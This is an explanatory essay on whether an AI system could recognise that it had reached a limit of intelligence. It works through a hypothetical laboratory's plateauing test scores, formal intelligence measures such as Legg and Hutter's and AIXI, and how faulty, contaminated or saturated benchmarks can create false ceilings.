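# Whether a system could tell that it has reached the limit of intelligence

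## What it means to reach the limit of intelligence

A limit of intelligence is a level of ability that no mind or machine of a given kind can exceed. In research on artificial intelligence (AI), the idea comes up mostly in discussions of the "intelligence explosion", a scenario I. J. Good described in 1965 in which a machine that surpasses people at designing machines builds a better machine, which builds a better one in turn. Researchers who model this process generally expect it to level off at some point. A process that has stopped because nothing more intelligent is possible can look identical to one that has stopped because nobody has found the next improvement yet.

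A hypothetical laboratory builds five AI systems in succession and gives each the same demanding test. They score 61, 84, 93, 94 and 94 per cent. The staff ask the fifth system how to build a better one, and it answers that none is possible. The scores are consistent with that answer, since the gains shrink from 23 points to 9, then to 1, then to nothing. But they are equally consistent with the laboratory having used up its good training data or its money, or with 6 per cent of the questions having wrong answers in the key.

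### Plateaus and ceilings

A plateau is an observed stretch without improvement, whatever its cause. A ceiling is a level on a stated measure that no system of a stated kind can exceed with stated resources. A measure is any rule that ranks or scores systems. The laboratory has observed a short plateau, but its fifth system has reported a ceiling.

Human play in the board game Go once levelled off below its limit. *Computers and chess masters* summarises work by Choi and colleagues, who tracked the quality of individual decisions in human games. Quality stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a free Go program based on deep learning came out. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off again about two points higher than before. Shin and colleagues found something close to a control group in the Korean Army, where Go players had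 no access to the program. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The players seem to have lacked better games to learn from, though an observer in 2016 could easily have taken the plateau for the limit of human play.

The second plateau is not the limit of skill at Go either, though it may be the limit for human players with the tutors they now have. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, whereas DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the two ratings are comparable, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero, based on the standard formula for converting a difference in Elo ratings into a chance of winning.

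The shape of a growth curve doesn't show why it flattens. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates this with the equation for logistic growth, in which an ability A increases at the rate kA − kA²/K. While A is small, the first term dominates and growth looks exponential. As A approaches K, the second term nearly cancels the first, and the curve flattens at height K. Ord allows two readings of the second term. The system may have less room to improve as it nears some kind of perfection, or its own size and complexity may be holding it back, in which case it stops short of any optimum.

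Progress in intelligence can stall before it reaches any limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, lists seven possible bottlenecks, including rising costs, research that gets harder as a field matures, and a deliberate slowdown. As an example of research getting harder, it cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. If the number of researchers had stayed fixed, chip progress would presumably have slowed, whatever the physical limits. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to say which bottlenecks would halt progress for years and which would only slow it.

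### What anyone claiming a ceiling has to name

"No better system is possible" is an unfinished sentence. Better at what, among which systems, and with how much time and computation? Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give a definition that forces an answer to each question. They fix a set of environments E, a rule V that gives a program its expected score in those environments, and a machine M. The best possible program is then

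l\* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

Here "argmax" means the program with the highest V. Changing the scoring rule, the environments or the machine may change which program is best and what the top score is.

Russell and Subramanian's chess example shows how little such a definition reveals about the best program. In the example, a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory plays under tournament conditions. Eight megabytes is about 67 million bits, so the memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. That number is enormous but finite, and a finite set of scores has a highest member, so at least one program must be the best chess player that this machine can run. Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot yet identify it.

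The limit depends on the time available as much as on the machine. Russell and Subramanian also describe three decision rules with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. They prove that under a fixed deadline the best choice is the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. The limit for these rules is therefore 0.5 with a six-second deadline and 0.7 with an eight-second one, and it has no definite value until a deadline is set.

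A claim about the limit of intelligence also needs to specify which systems it covers. Genewein and colleagues consider the possibility that individual AI systems stall near human level because they learn mainly from human concepts, but note that large groups of such systems might still go far beyond it. In that case, we could infer very little about what AI can do from the limit on individual systems.

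For the invented laboratory, a complete claim might be that no neural network trained on this kind of data, with this much computation, can score above 94 per cent on this test. That claim could be true even if the fifth system's unqualified statement is false.

### Six kinds of ceiling

Ord distinguishes six levels at which an AI system's abilities might stop growing. The table's last column applies them to the invented case.

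| Ceiling | Why ability might stop there, according to Ord | Could the laboratory have hit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner must run experiments, can lose an unbalanced game, and may face prediction problems that it cannot solve | Very unlikely, and the scores could not show it |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | With the best algorithms and hardware, our solar system still has only one star, and expansion beyond it is slow | No, unless its algorithms and hardware were already optimal |
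| Hardware paradigm | An optimal silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits on computation | Unlikely; a shortage of chips would bite first |
| Algorithmic paradigm | An optimal neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computation | Yes, if all five systems share one basic design |
| Training data | The data we have, or could gather along the way, lack much information, especially what people cannot put into words | Yes |
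| Earlier limits | Something inherent in the starting system may stall the climb before any of the above | Yes, especially if each system helped to build the next |

The three most likely candidates also leave the most room for improvement beyond them. A laboratory limited by its data can look for other data, and one limited by its algorithms can try different ones, as the Go players in effect did when they got a new teacher. Ord complains that discussions of the intelligence explosion sometimes assume it would reach the first ceiling, and then picture the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. If it can stop at the fifth or sixth ceiling, two explosions that begin from different systems may end at different levels of intelligence.

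Genewein and colleagues offer a thought experiment that bears on the training-data ceiling. A modern model is trained on the usual quantity of text, but all the scientific content comes from before Newton. They think such a model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism to reason with. Other researchers may disagree, but the example shows how a system could learn all it can from its training data and, with no notion of what was missing, report that nothing remained to learn.

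The first ceiling could affect test results in one modest way. Suppose 6 per cent of a test's questions ask for predictions that no reasoner could make from the information supplied, such as the exact weather at some place a year ahead. Then, lucky guesses aside, no mind could score above 94 per cent. This limit would be real, but it would apply only to that test, and two systems that both reached it might differ enormously in everything else.

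### Refuting a limit and establishing one

A claim about a ceiling on intelligence covers every system in the stated class, including those nobody has built. One better system would refute the claim, but failed attempts to build one do not prove it, however many there are, because a better system may be one that nobody has tried to build.

Go again shows how quickly a claim to have reached the limit can be refuted. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none, and it won all its games against other leading grandmasters. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". AlphaGo Master had not touched it either, since within months AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself with no knowledge beyond the rules,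 beat it by 89 games to 11.

A better result refutes a claimed ceiling only if the claim covers the system that achieved it. If the invented laboratory built a sixth system with ten times the computation and it scored 97 per cent, that would refute the fifth system's sweeping statement, but not a ceiling claimed only for the original amount of computation. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's victory could not refute a ceiling claimed only for programs that learn from human games, because it did not learn from them. The margin also has to be larger than chance would produce.

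Failed searches for something more intelligent are some evidence of a limit, but how strong that evidence is depends on how widely people have searched. Five systems from one laboratory, probably built along similar lines, are a small sample of the possible systems. People searched far more extensively for good Go moves, over thousands of years of play, and players were still more than a thousand Elo points below a machine. Similar minds that learn from one another can miss the same things for a very long time.

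The other way to establish a ceiling is to check every case. This is easy in tic-tac-toe, where players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders. A computer can follow every game to its end and confirm that no strategy guarantees a better result than the one being tested. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses the game as its example of a small world in which intelligence has an undisputed upper limit, because nobody can play more intelligently than the best strategy, and a faster computer would only carry out that strategy sooner.

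Chess has a best strategy too. A program could in principle find it by minimax search, which follows every line of play to the end and then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. Hutter calls this computationally infeasible in our universe, although he allows that the universe might contain enough matter to build an optimal chess player, but probably not an optimal Go player. So chess players know that a best strategy exists without knowing what it looks like. Even if some program already played perfectly, nobody could confirm it by minimax search.

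Russell and Subramanian note that a chess program that insisted on searching to the end of every game would run out of time and lose. Under a time limit, the best player is a different program, with its own limit on how well it can play. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a solution is optimal without checking every case, but for general intelligence they would first need to know whether the chosen measure has a maximum that a system can reach.

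### Three observers

How much anyone can learn about a ceiling also depends on where they stand. The fifth system judges from inside, using only the reasoning and evidence available to the system whose limit is in question. It may know a good deal about its own workings, but if it lacks some concept that a better system would need, it will probably lack it while assessing itself too. (Hutter makes a related division between participants in an intelligence explosion and people watching from outside.)

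An equal would be, for example, a rival laboratory's system that also scores 94 per cent. It could follow the fifth system's arguments and look for flaws in them. It would be most useful if it was developed differently, since a near copy would tend to miss the same flaws.

If the laboratory's staff would score below 94 themselves, they are weaker judges, meaning people or systems less capable at the task than the system they assess. In Go, humans cannot measure AlphaGo Zero's rating by playing it, because they lose every match and would also lose every match to a somewhat weaker program. Its rating of 5,185 comes from games between programs. Yet any beginner can see from a result of 89 to 11 which program is stronger. Weaker judges can therefore see that a supposed ceiling has been exceeded, provided that two strong systems compete and clear rules decide who has won. No such rules exist for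 much of what people want from intelligence, such as a sound policy or a good theory, and Genewein and colleagues count the evaluation of general intelligence above human level among the unsolved problems.

Someone assessing the fifth system's claim would have to make several checks, examining the measure before the proof, because even a valid proof does little to support the claim if it concerns the wrong measure.

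1. Fix the measure, and ask whether it has a top.
2. Rule out a fault in the test, in the way the staff ran it, or in the trend they drew from the scores.
3. Look for a proof that nothing better exists.
4. Find out what the system can learn by testing itself.
5. Find out what weaker judges can establish, whether alone or with the help of other capable systems.

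## Choosing a measure and asking whether it has a top

The invented laboratory's test covers only the questions its staff put into it. A claim about intelligence in general needs a much broader measure, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes one for any agent, from a fly to a chess computer. An IQ score would not work because it only places a person relative to a population, and the population of machines keeps changing. Legg and Hutter start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then express it as a formula.

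### Legg and Hutter's measure

An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything observed so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess is one environment and a maze is another.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
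- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and each extra bit in the environment's shortest program halves it. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, since there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

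Suppose there are only two environments, L and R, and each ends after a single choice between left and right. In L, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. In R, the rewards are reversed. If the shortest program for L is 2 bits long and the shortest for R is 5 bits long, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that goes left scores 1/4 × 1 + 1/32 × 0 = 0.25, and an agent that goes right scores about 0.03. Full reward in both environments would come to about 0.28, but no agent can get it, because an agent can't tell L from R before it chooses. The top score is therefore 0.25, and the agent that achieves it gets no reward in R.

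When the measure uses the full set of environments, breadth matters a lot. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which carries a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. At each step, AIXI considers the weight of every environment in E and how well that environment fits what has happened so far. It then picks the action with the highest expected future reward. The formula adds up this same quantity, so no agent can score higher. In the toy case, AIXI goes left.

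Nobody could run AIXI, because it needs exact values of K, and no program can compute those in general. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that no computable agent reaches the top score, but they prove that computable agents can come as close to it as anyone likes. One such agent stores AIXI's first k actions for every possible history in a table, follows the table for k steps, and then does anything. Later rewards count for less and less, so a long enough table makes the shortfall as small as required. (This proves that the agent exists, but not that anyone could fill in the table.)

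The measure therefore has a top, but there is no best computable agent. Every computable agent scores below AIXI, and another with a longer table can score closer to it. If the laboratory's fifth system claimed that no program could outscore it on this measure, the claim would be false. A best computable agent does exist when only a fixed number of steps count, because a finite table can then hold every action that matters.

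Legg and Hutter suggest turning their definition into a test by generating environments at random and averaging an agent's results. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test this way is not straightforward. Such a test could only estimate the score, because it would use a finite sample of environments.

### The most intelligent agent, according to which machine?

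The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes every value of K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a switch could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor as long as the machines were simple.

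In the toy case, though, a shift of three bits is enough to reverse the ranking. On another machine, L might take 5 bits and R 2. The agent that goes right then scores 0.25 and the agent that goes left about 0.03.

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it uses one reference machine and the assessor scores it with another. They also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

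Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior. They pick any computable rule of behaviour and give a very large weight to an environment that looks normal while the agent obeys the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. AIXI then obeys the rule unless it already expects very little reward from doing so. Obeying produces the same observations whether or not the penalty is real, so AIXI never learns that it isn't. In one example, AIXI has to predict a string of bits and follows a rule that gets every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

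A system that only predicts does not have this problem. Each new bit corrects it whatever it guessed, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. An agent gets no such correction about actions it never takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions more exploration as a remedy for AIXI's failure to learn, but this would not remove the assessor's problem, since the score would still depend on the machine.

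It is hard to define a "natural" machine in a way that excludes the rigged ones, even though those look contrived. Leike and Hutter can make AIXI obey unless its expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum, using a machine that needs only 10 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one. They also consider requiring short translations in both directions between a candidate machine and some standard one, but then the choice of standard machine needs its own justification. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, so "the most intelligent agent" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies the machine.

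Even with a sensible machine, the highest-scoring agent may not be the one that people on Earth would want. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with much built-in knowledge of our surroundings do better on Earth than AIXI, which starts with none. For example, Google's self-driving system would drive more safely than AIXI, although AIXI would do better in environments unrelated to driving.

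One way to avoid weights is to claim only that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Economists call this Pareto optimality. AIXI has the property, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other agent has it too. Any rival that gets more reward somewhere must at some point act differently, and some environment gives full reward for the original agent's choice at that point and none for the rival's. The fifth system could truthfully report that it is Pareto optimal, but so could any other system, however simple.

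A similar difficulty arises with much smaller sets of tasks. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. Without a rule for weighing skill at chess against skill at poker, neither program is the best, even if no other program surpasses either of them.

### A ranking without a top

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander ranks agents by what they know instead of the reward they earn. He imagines an agent shut in an empty room, listing facts forever. Every entry is true, the list includes everything that follows logically from its entries, and a computer program could generate the whole list.

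Alexander measures these agents with ordinals, which extend counting past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and much later ω × 2 and ω². He uses programs as names for ordinals. A program that prints nothing is a name for 0, and a program that prints that program is a name for 1. In general, a program that prints only such names is a name for the smallest ordinal above all those it prints. A program that keeps printing names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever is therefore a name for ω.

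The ordinals with names of this kind are the computable ordinals. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal above all those whose names it knows to be genuine. An agent that knows names for all the whole numbers and no other ordinals is at level ω. If it also knows that the looping program is a genuine name, it is at level ω + 1.

Alexander proves that the level of every such agent is a computable ordinal. There is no largest computable ordinal, because a program that prints a name for any one of them is itself a name for the next. For any genuine name, there could be an agent that knows it is genuine. So another agent of the same idealised kind could always have a higher level, and the ranking has no top. The levels do have an upper bound, the first ordinal that no program names, but no agent of this kind reaches it, just as no computable agent reaches AIXI's score. However, a computable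 agent can get very close to AIXI's score, while infinitely many levels always remain above any of Alexander's agents.

Ordinals also allow endless progress that never passes a fixed point. Alexander imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing sub-agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, while deliberately keeping them all less intelligent than itself. If intelligence were measured in whole numbers, the sub-agents would eventually overtake the master. With ordinals, they can climb through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on forever while the master stays above them at ω.

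His main theorem is that if agent A knows agent B's code, and knows that B is always truthful, then A's level is strictly higher than B's. This is because A can write a program that prints every ordinal name B knows. Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that all these names are genuine. A also has to know the basic rule for names, which makes the new program a genuine name for an ordinal above all those B knows.

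No agent can therefore know both its own code and its own truthfulness, since it would then rank above itself. Alexander credits this result to Reinhardt, who proved it in 1985.

Alexander takes his theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion. A system that designs a successor presumably knows the successor's code, and if it designed the successor well, it also knows that the successor's mathematics is sound. The successor would then rank below its designer. He allows one exception, where two systems each write half of a third system and keep their halves secret from each other.

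There seems to be a much wider exception, because the theorem restricts only designers who can fully vouch for what they build. Engineers who train a neural network can't, since they have its code but nothing like a proof that everything it asserts is true. Alexander's scale also covers only one kind of mathematical knowledge. He compares it to IQ, since both give a single number to something that probably can't be ranked in a single order.

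### Rescaling the scores

After deciding what to measure, an assessor still has to choose a scale. Hutter considers chess programs with scores from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for optimal play. A program whose score I rises steadily to 1 reaches the top of this scale, but if the assessor uses 1/(1 − I) instead, the program's score goes to infinity, even though its moves are the same. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because an extra 0.001 seems only a tiny gain in intelligence wherever it occurs. But he allows that among agents close to the top, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives.

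The choice of scale affects how the laboratory's results look. The last two columns of the table show the average number of questions per wrong answer, calculated from the test scores using Hutter's second formula.

| System | Score (per cent) | Gain | Questions per wrong answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | – | 2.6 | – |
| 2 | 84 | 23 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 93 | 9 | 14.3 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 94 | 1 | 16.7 | 2.4 |
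| 5 | 94 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |

Each gain is smaller than the one before when measured in percentages, but the third system brought the largest gain when measured in questions per wrong answer. Someone who inferred a ceiling from the shrinking gains would therefore be relying partly on the choice of scale. The last gain is zero on both scales, because no rescaling that preserves the systems' ranking can turn a tie into a gain.

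Ord makes a related point about Elo ratings, which are logarithms of players' underlying strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and a 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gained 400 points a year would improve linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds. In this case, the choice of scale doesn't affect whether there is a top, because one scale can grow without limit only if the other does too.

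In other pairs of scales, one has a maximum and the other does not. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, which goes to infinity as a system's success rate reaches 100 per cent. Ord describes the time horizon reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean only that a system never fails at the kinds of task in the benchmark. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computation.

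An infinite score can correspond to a finite achievement, and a finite maximum on the scale doesn't show that any system can reach it. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the systems, so it can't change which one is best or whether there is a best one.

### Limits of the mind and limits of the task

Sometimes a score stops rising because no better performance on the task is possible. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two kinds of task that leave little room above human ability. Some, like tic-tac-toe, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly, and the paper describes these as having a low ceiling.

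The main example is predicting chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the initial measurements are a thousand times more precise than the forecast needs to be. The forecast stays useful for about ten days, and each further ten days requires measurements another thousand times more precise. Precision cannot increase forever, because quantum mechanics implies some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify that too.

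Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become worse than a guess from historical climate data after about 10 days. That figure may well change as methods improve, but their argument depends only on there being some limit that thinking harder cannot remove.

Intelligence still helps with chaotic systems up to a point. The statistics of the motion are often predictable when the details are not, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But it could not recover information that the chaos has destroyed. Heninger and Johnson think that some human behaviour is probably unpredictable for this reason, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much chaos in single neurons affects the brain as a whole.

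An assessor can sometimes find out which kind of limit a system has hit by changing the information the system receives. If better instruments improve every forecaster's results, but replacing one forecaster with a cleverer one does not, the limit is probably in the data. Legg and Hutter's measure does not separate the two kinds of limit. Even AIXI scores less than 1, because the environments include one that gives no reward whatever the agent does.

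### What physics settles

Every mind needs matter to compute with, and physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter can do. Yampolskiy cites research on the limits set by the speed of light, quantum noise and gravity. He concludes that the matter available in the universe puts a theoretical upper limit on intelligence, though he says we are obviously far from it.

This does settle whether a best system exists if the claim fixes the machine's size. The reasoning about the 8-megabyte chess computer also applies to a computer the size of a planet. Fixed memory also ends the series of ever longer tables that approach AIXI's score, since each longer table needs more memory.

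We can learn much less from physics about where the limit lies. To turn a bound on operations per second into a bound on test scores, we would need to know what the best program would do with those operations, and nobody does. If today's programs use their hardware badly, there may be enormous room for improvement without new hardware. But Yampolskiy argues that, on standard assumptions about computational difficulty, certain problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and better approximations will come from more hardware rather than more intelligence.

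There is also no reason to expect the limit to lie near human ability. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* is a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning against building superintelligence. The page accepts that intelligence is not a single quantity and that progress can hit bottlenecks, but it points out that humans still far surpass chimpanzees and argues that AI could surpass humans by a similar margin.

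### What an assessor has to write down

Before examining the fifth system's claim, an assessor would have to settle the following points.

1. **The tasks and their weights.** If the laboratory counts every question equally, it should say why. Anyone using Legg and Hutter's measure has to name the reference machine.
2. **The systems and their resources.** The claim might cover all programs that fit in a certain memory and answer within an hour. With no such restriction, it is false on Legg and Hutter's measure before anyone runs a test.
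3. **What the systems know and can observe.** A system with built-in knowledge of the subject, or with better instruments, may beat a more general one.
4. **What "limit" means.** The fifth system might be claiming to be the best, to be unbeaten on every part of the test at once, or to be within half a point of the best possible score.
5. **The scale.** If the argument relies on shrinking gains, the assessor should check whether they also shrink in questions per wrong answer.
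6. **The highest score that the task allows.** The assessor needs to know whether the laboratory's questions leave any room above 94 per cent.

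## Ruling out a ceiling in the test, the set-up or the trend

The invented laboratory's fourth and fifth systems both scored 94 per cent. Suppose the test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on six of them. A system that answers every question correctly will score 94, and so will any better system. The plateau would come from the marking, so it would not be evidence that the systems had reached a limit.

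### Wrong answers in the key

A short formula gives the effect of a faulty key:

score = (1 − f) × p + f × m

- f is the share of questions for which the key is wrong.
- p is the share of the remaining questions that the system gets right.
- m is the chance that, on a faulty question, the system gives the same wrong answer as the key.

With f = 0.06 and m = 0, no score can exceed 94 per cent. The laboratory's systems, which scored 61, 84, 93, 94 and 94, would then have got 65, 89, 99, 100 and 100 per cent of the sound questions right. Rescaling makes the difference look even larger, since the fourth system would go from one wrong answer in 17 questions to none.

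A system can score above 94 only by agreeing with the key where the key is wrong. It might share a misconception with whoever wrote the key, or it might have seen the key in its training data. Either way, a rise from 94 to 97 would not indicate greater intelligence.

The staff can look for faulty keys by comparing the systems' mistakes. If the fourth and fifth systems miss the same six questions and give the same answers to them, the key may be wrong. Two similar systems might also share a mistaken belief, so somebody still has to work out the six answers independently. If the systems miss different questions, they are probably making slips.

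Some published benchmarks have had far worse answer keys. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, uses to compare AI systems. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a second version a month later. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 per cent.

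In Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which holds the hardest problems, 19 of the original 50 had errors. If a correct solver had lost the mark on each of these, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 per cent. The real limit was probably higher, because a solver can sometimes guess the intended question. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by a digital agency, reports that the corrections raised all the systems' scores and left their rankings much the same. Correcting faulty answer keys would tend to have this effect, because the faults lower every system's score. The strongest systems lose the most marks, which flattens the top of a trend.

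In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the company's new model a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4, which the old key might have put out of reach. (OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so its own figure calls for some caution.)

### Tests that pass bad work and fail good work

Programming benchmarks have no answer key as such. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from public code repositories, the system has to repair a program, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

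OpenAI had software engineers review 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that was not in the task description. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

If nobody could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. The rise from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent would then have closed more than two-thirds of the gap to that maximum. Progress may have looked slow because scores were approaching the benchmark's ceiling.

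That limit was not firm either, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The model's written reasoning for one task included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't mention, along with the software release that introduced it. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of some tasks, which showed that their training data had included at least some of the benchmark.

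In July 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, the newer benchmark it had recommended. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a best score of 80.3 per cent on the 731 public tasks, up from 23.3 per cent eight months earlier, and estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. If no solution could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70 per cent, so the 80.3 per cent score needs explaining.

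Part of the explanation is that "broken" covers both hidden tests that reject correct work and hidden tests that check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The counts come from two separate reviews, one by AI agents supervised by a researcher and one by experienced engineers.

| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks that the best model must have passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
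| Tasks where weak tests were the main fault | about 30 | about 69 |

The third row follows from the score. A model that passes 80.3 per cent of 731 tasks passes about 587. Even if those include every sound task, the rest must be broken ones. Weak tests are too rare to account for all of these. In the other cases, the model must have met the tests' requirements even though the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed the missing requirement from the surrounding code, or remembered it. In its February post, OpenAI also reported some memorised tasks in SWE-bench Pro, though fewer and less blatant ones, and the company gives no breakdown of the 80.3 per cent.

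The faults therefore pushed the score both up and down, so subtracting 30 from 100 does not give the true figure. The audit may also have missed some faults, because both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged and left out the other 445. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

An assessor who rechecks only the questions that systems fail will find the faults that lower scores but miss those that raise them, so it is better to recheck a random sample of the passes as well.

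### Questions that are too easy

Even a perfect key is little help once strong systems get nearly everything right. Examiners have studied this problem for decades under the name of item-response theory, which models the chance that a test-taker answers a given question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a measures how sharply the question separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones. P is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 1 as ability rises further above difficulty.

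An examiner learns most about ability from a question whose outcome is least certain. In the theory, the amount learned is the question's information, a²P(1 − P). The standard error of the ability estimate, its typical error from chance alone, is approximately 1 over the square root of the total information from all the questions. The table applies this to a test of 100 equally difficult questions with a = 1.

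| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Standard error of the ability estimate | Extra marks from one more unit of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.20 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 0.31 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

In the third row, a system that improves by a whole unit gains about one mark, and luck alone moves the score by about that much. The test is saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer separate strong systems from stronger ones. Reducing the standard error to 0.20 again would take about 1,400 questions of the same difficulty, or 100 questions that are four units harder.

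A perfect score is even less informative about how far a system's ability extends. If a system gets all 100 questions right, the formula fits better the higher we set its ability, so the best estimate is infinite. The examiner can conclude only that the system's ability is probably at least 3.5 units above the difficulty of the questions. The system might be at the limit of intelligence or far below it.

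The number of saturated benchmarks is growing quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers 37 benchmarks that test what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra saturates ten of them, scoring at least 98 per cent, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 saturated four.

Harder questions can remove a ceiling in the test, but someone has to write them and know the answers. *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings* (Truong and Truong, 2026) proposes generating them by computer. In its benchmark, a system must build an object from raw materials in a limited number of actions. The generator can keep making tasks harder by adding steps and constraints and hiding more information, and it guarantees that each task has a solution of a known length.

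They measure the hardest level at which a system succeeds at least 70 per cent of the time, and track how that level changes. They call this level a ceiling, but it can move, so it is closer to what we have called a plateau. They report only qualitative results, which support the design more than any finding about real systems. Another remedy is to set problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent on a set of 68 open mathematical problems. Its 98 per cent on Tier 4 was therefore nowhere near a ceiling on mathematical ability.

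Item-response theory assumes that one number captures a test-taker's ability and that all test-takers find roughly the same questions hard. AI systems often fail questions that people find easy and correctly answer ones that people find hard. A new type of question might therefore separate two systems that tie on every existing type.

### What the set-up holds back

A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, time and computation that testers use to bring out what a system can do. On one day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on the same benchmark.

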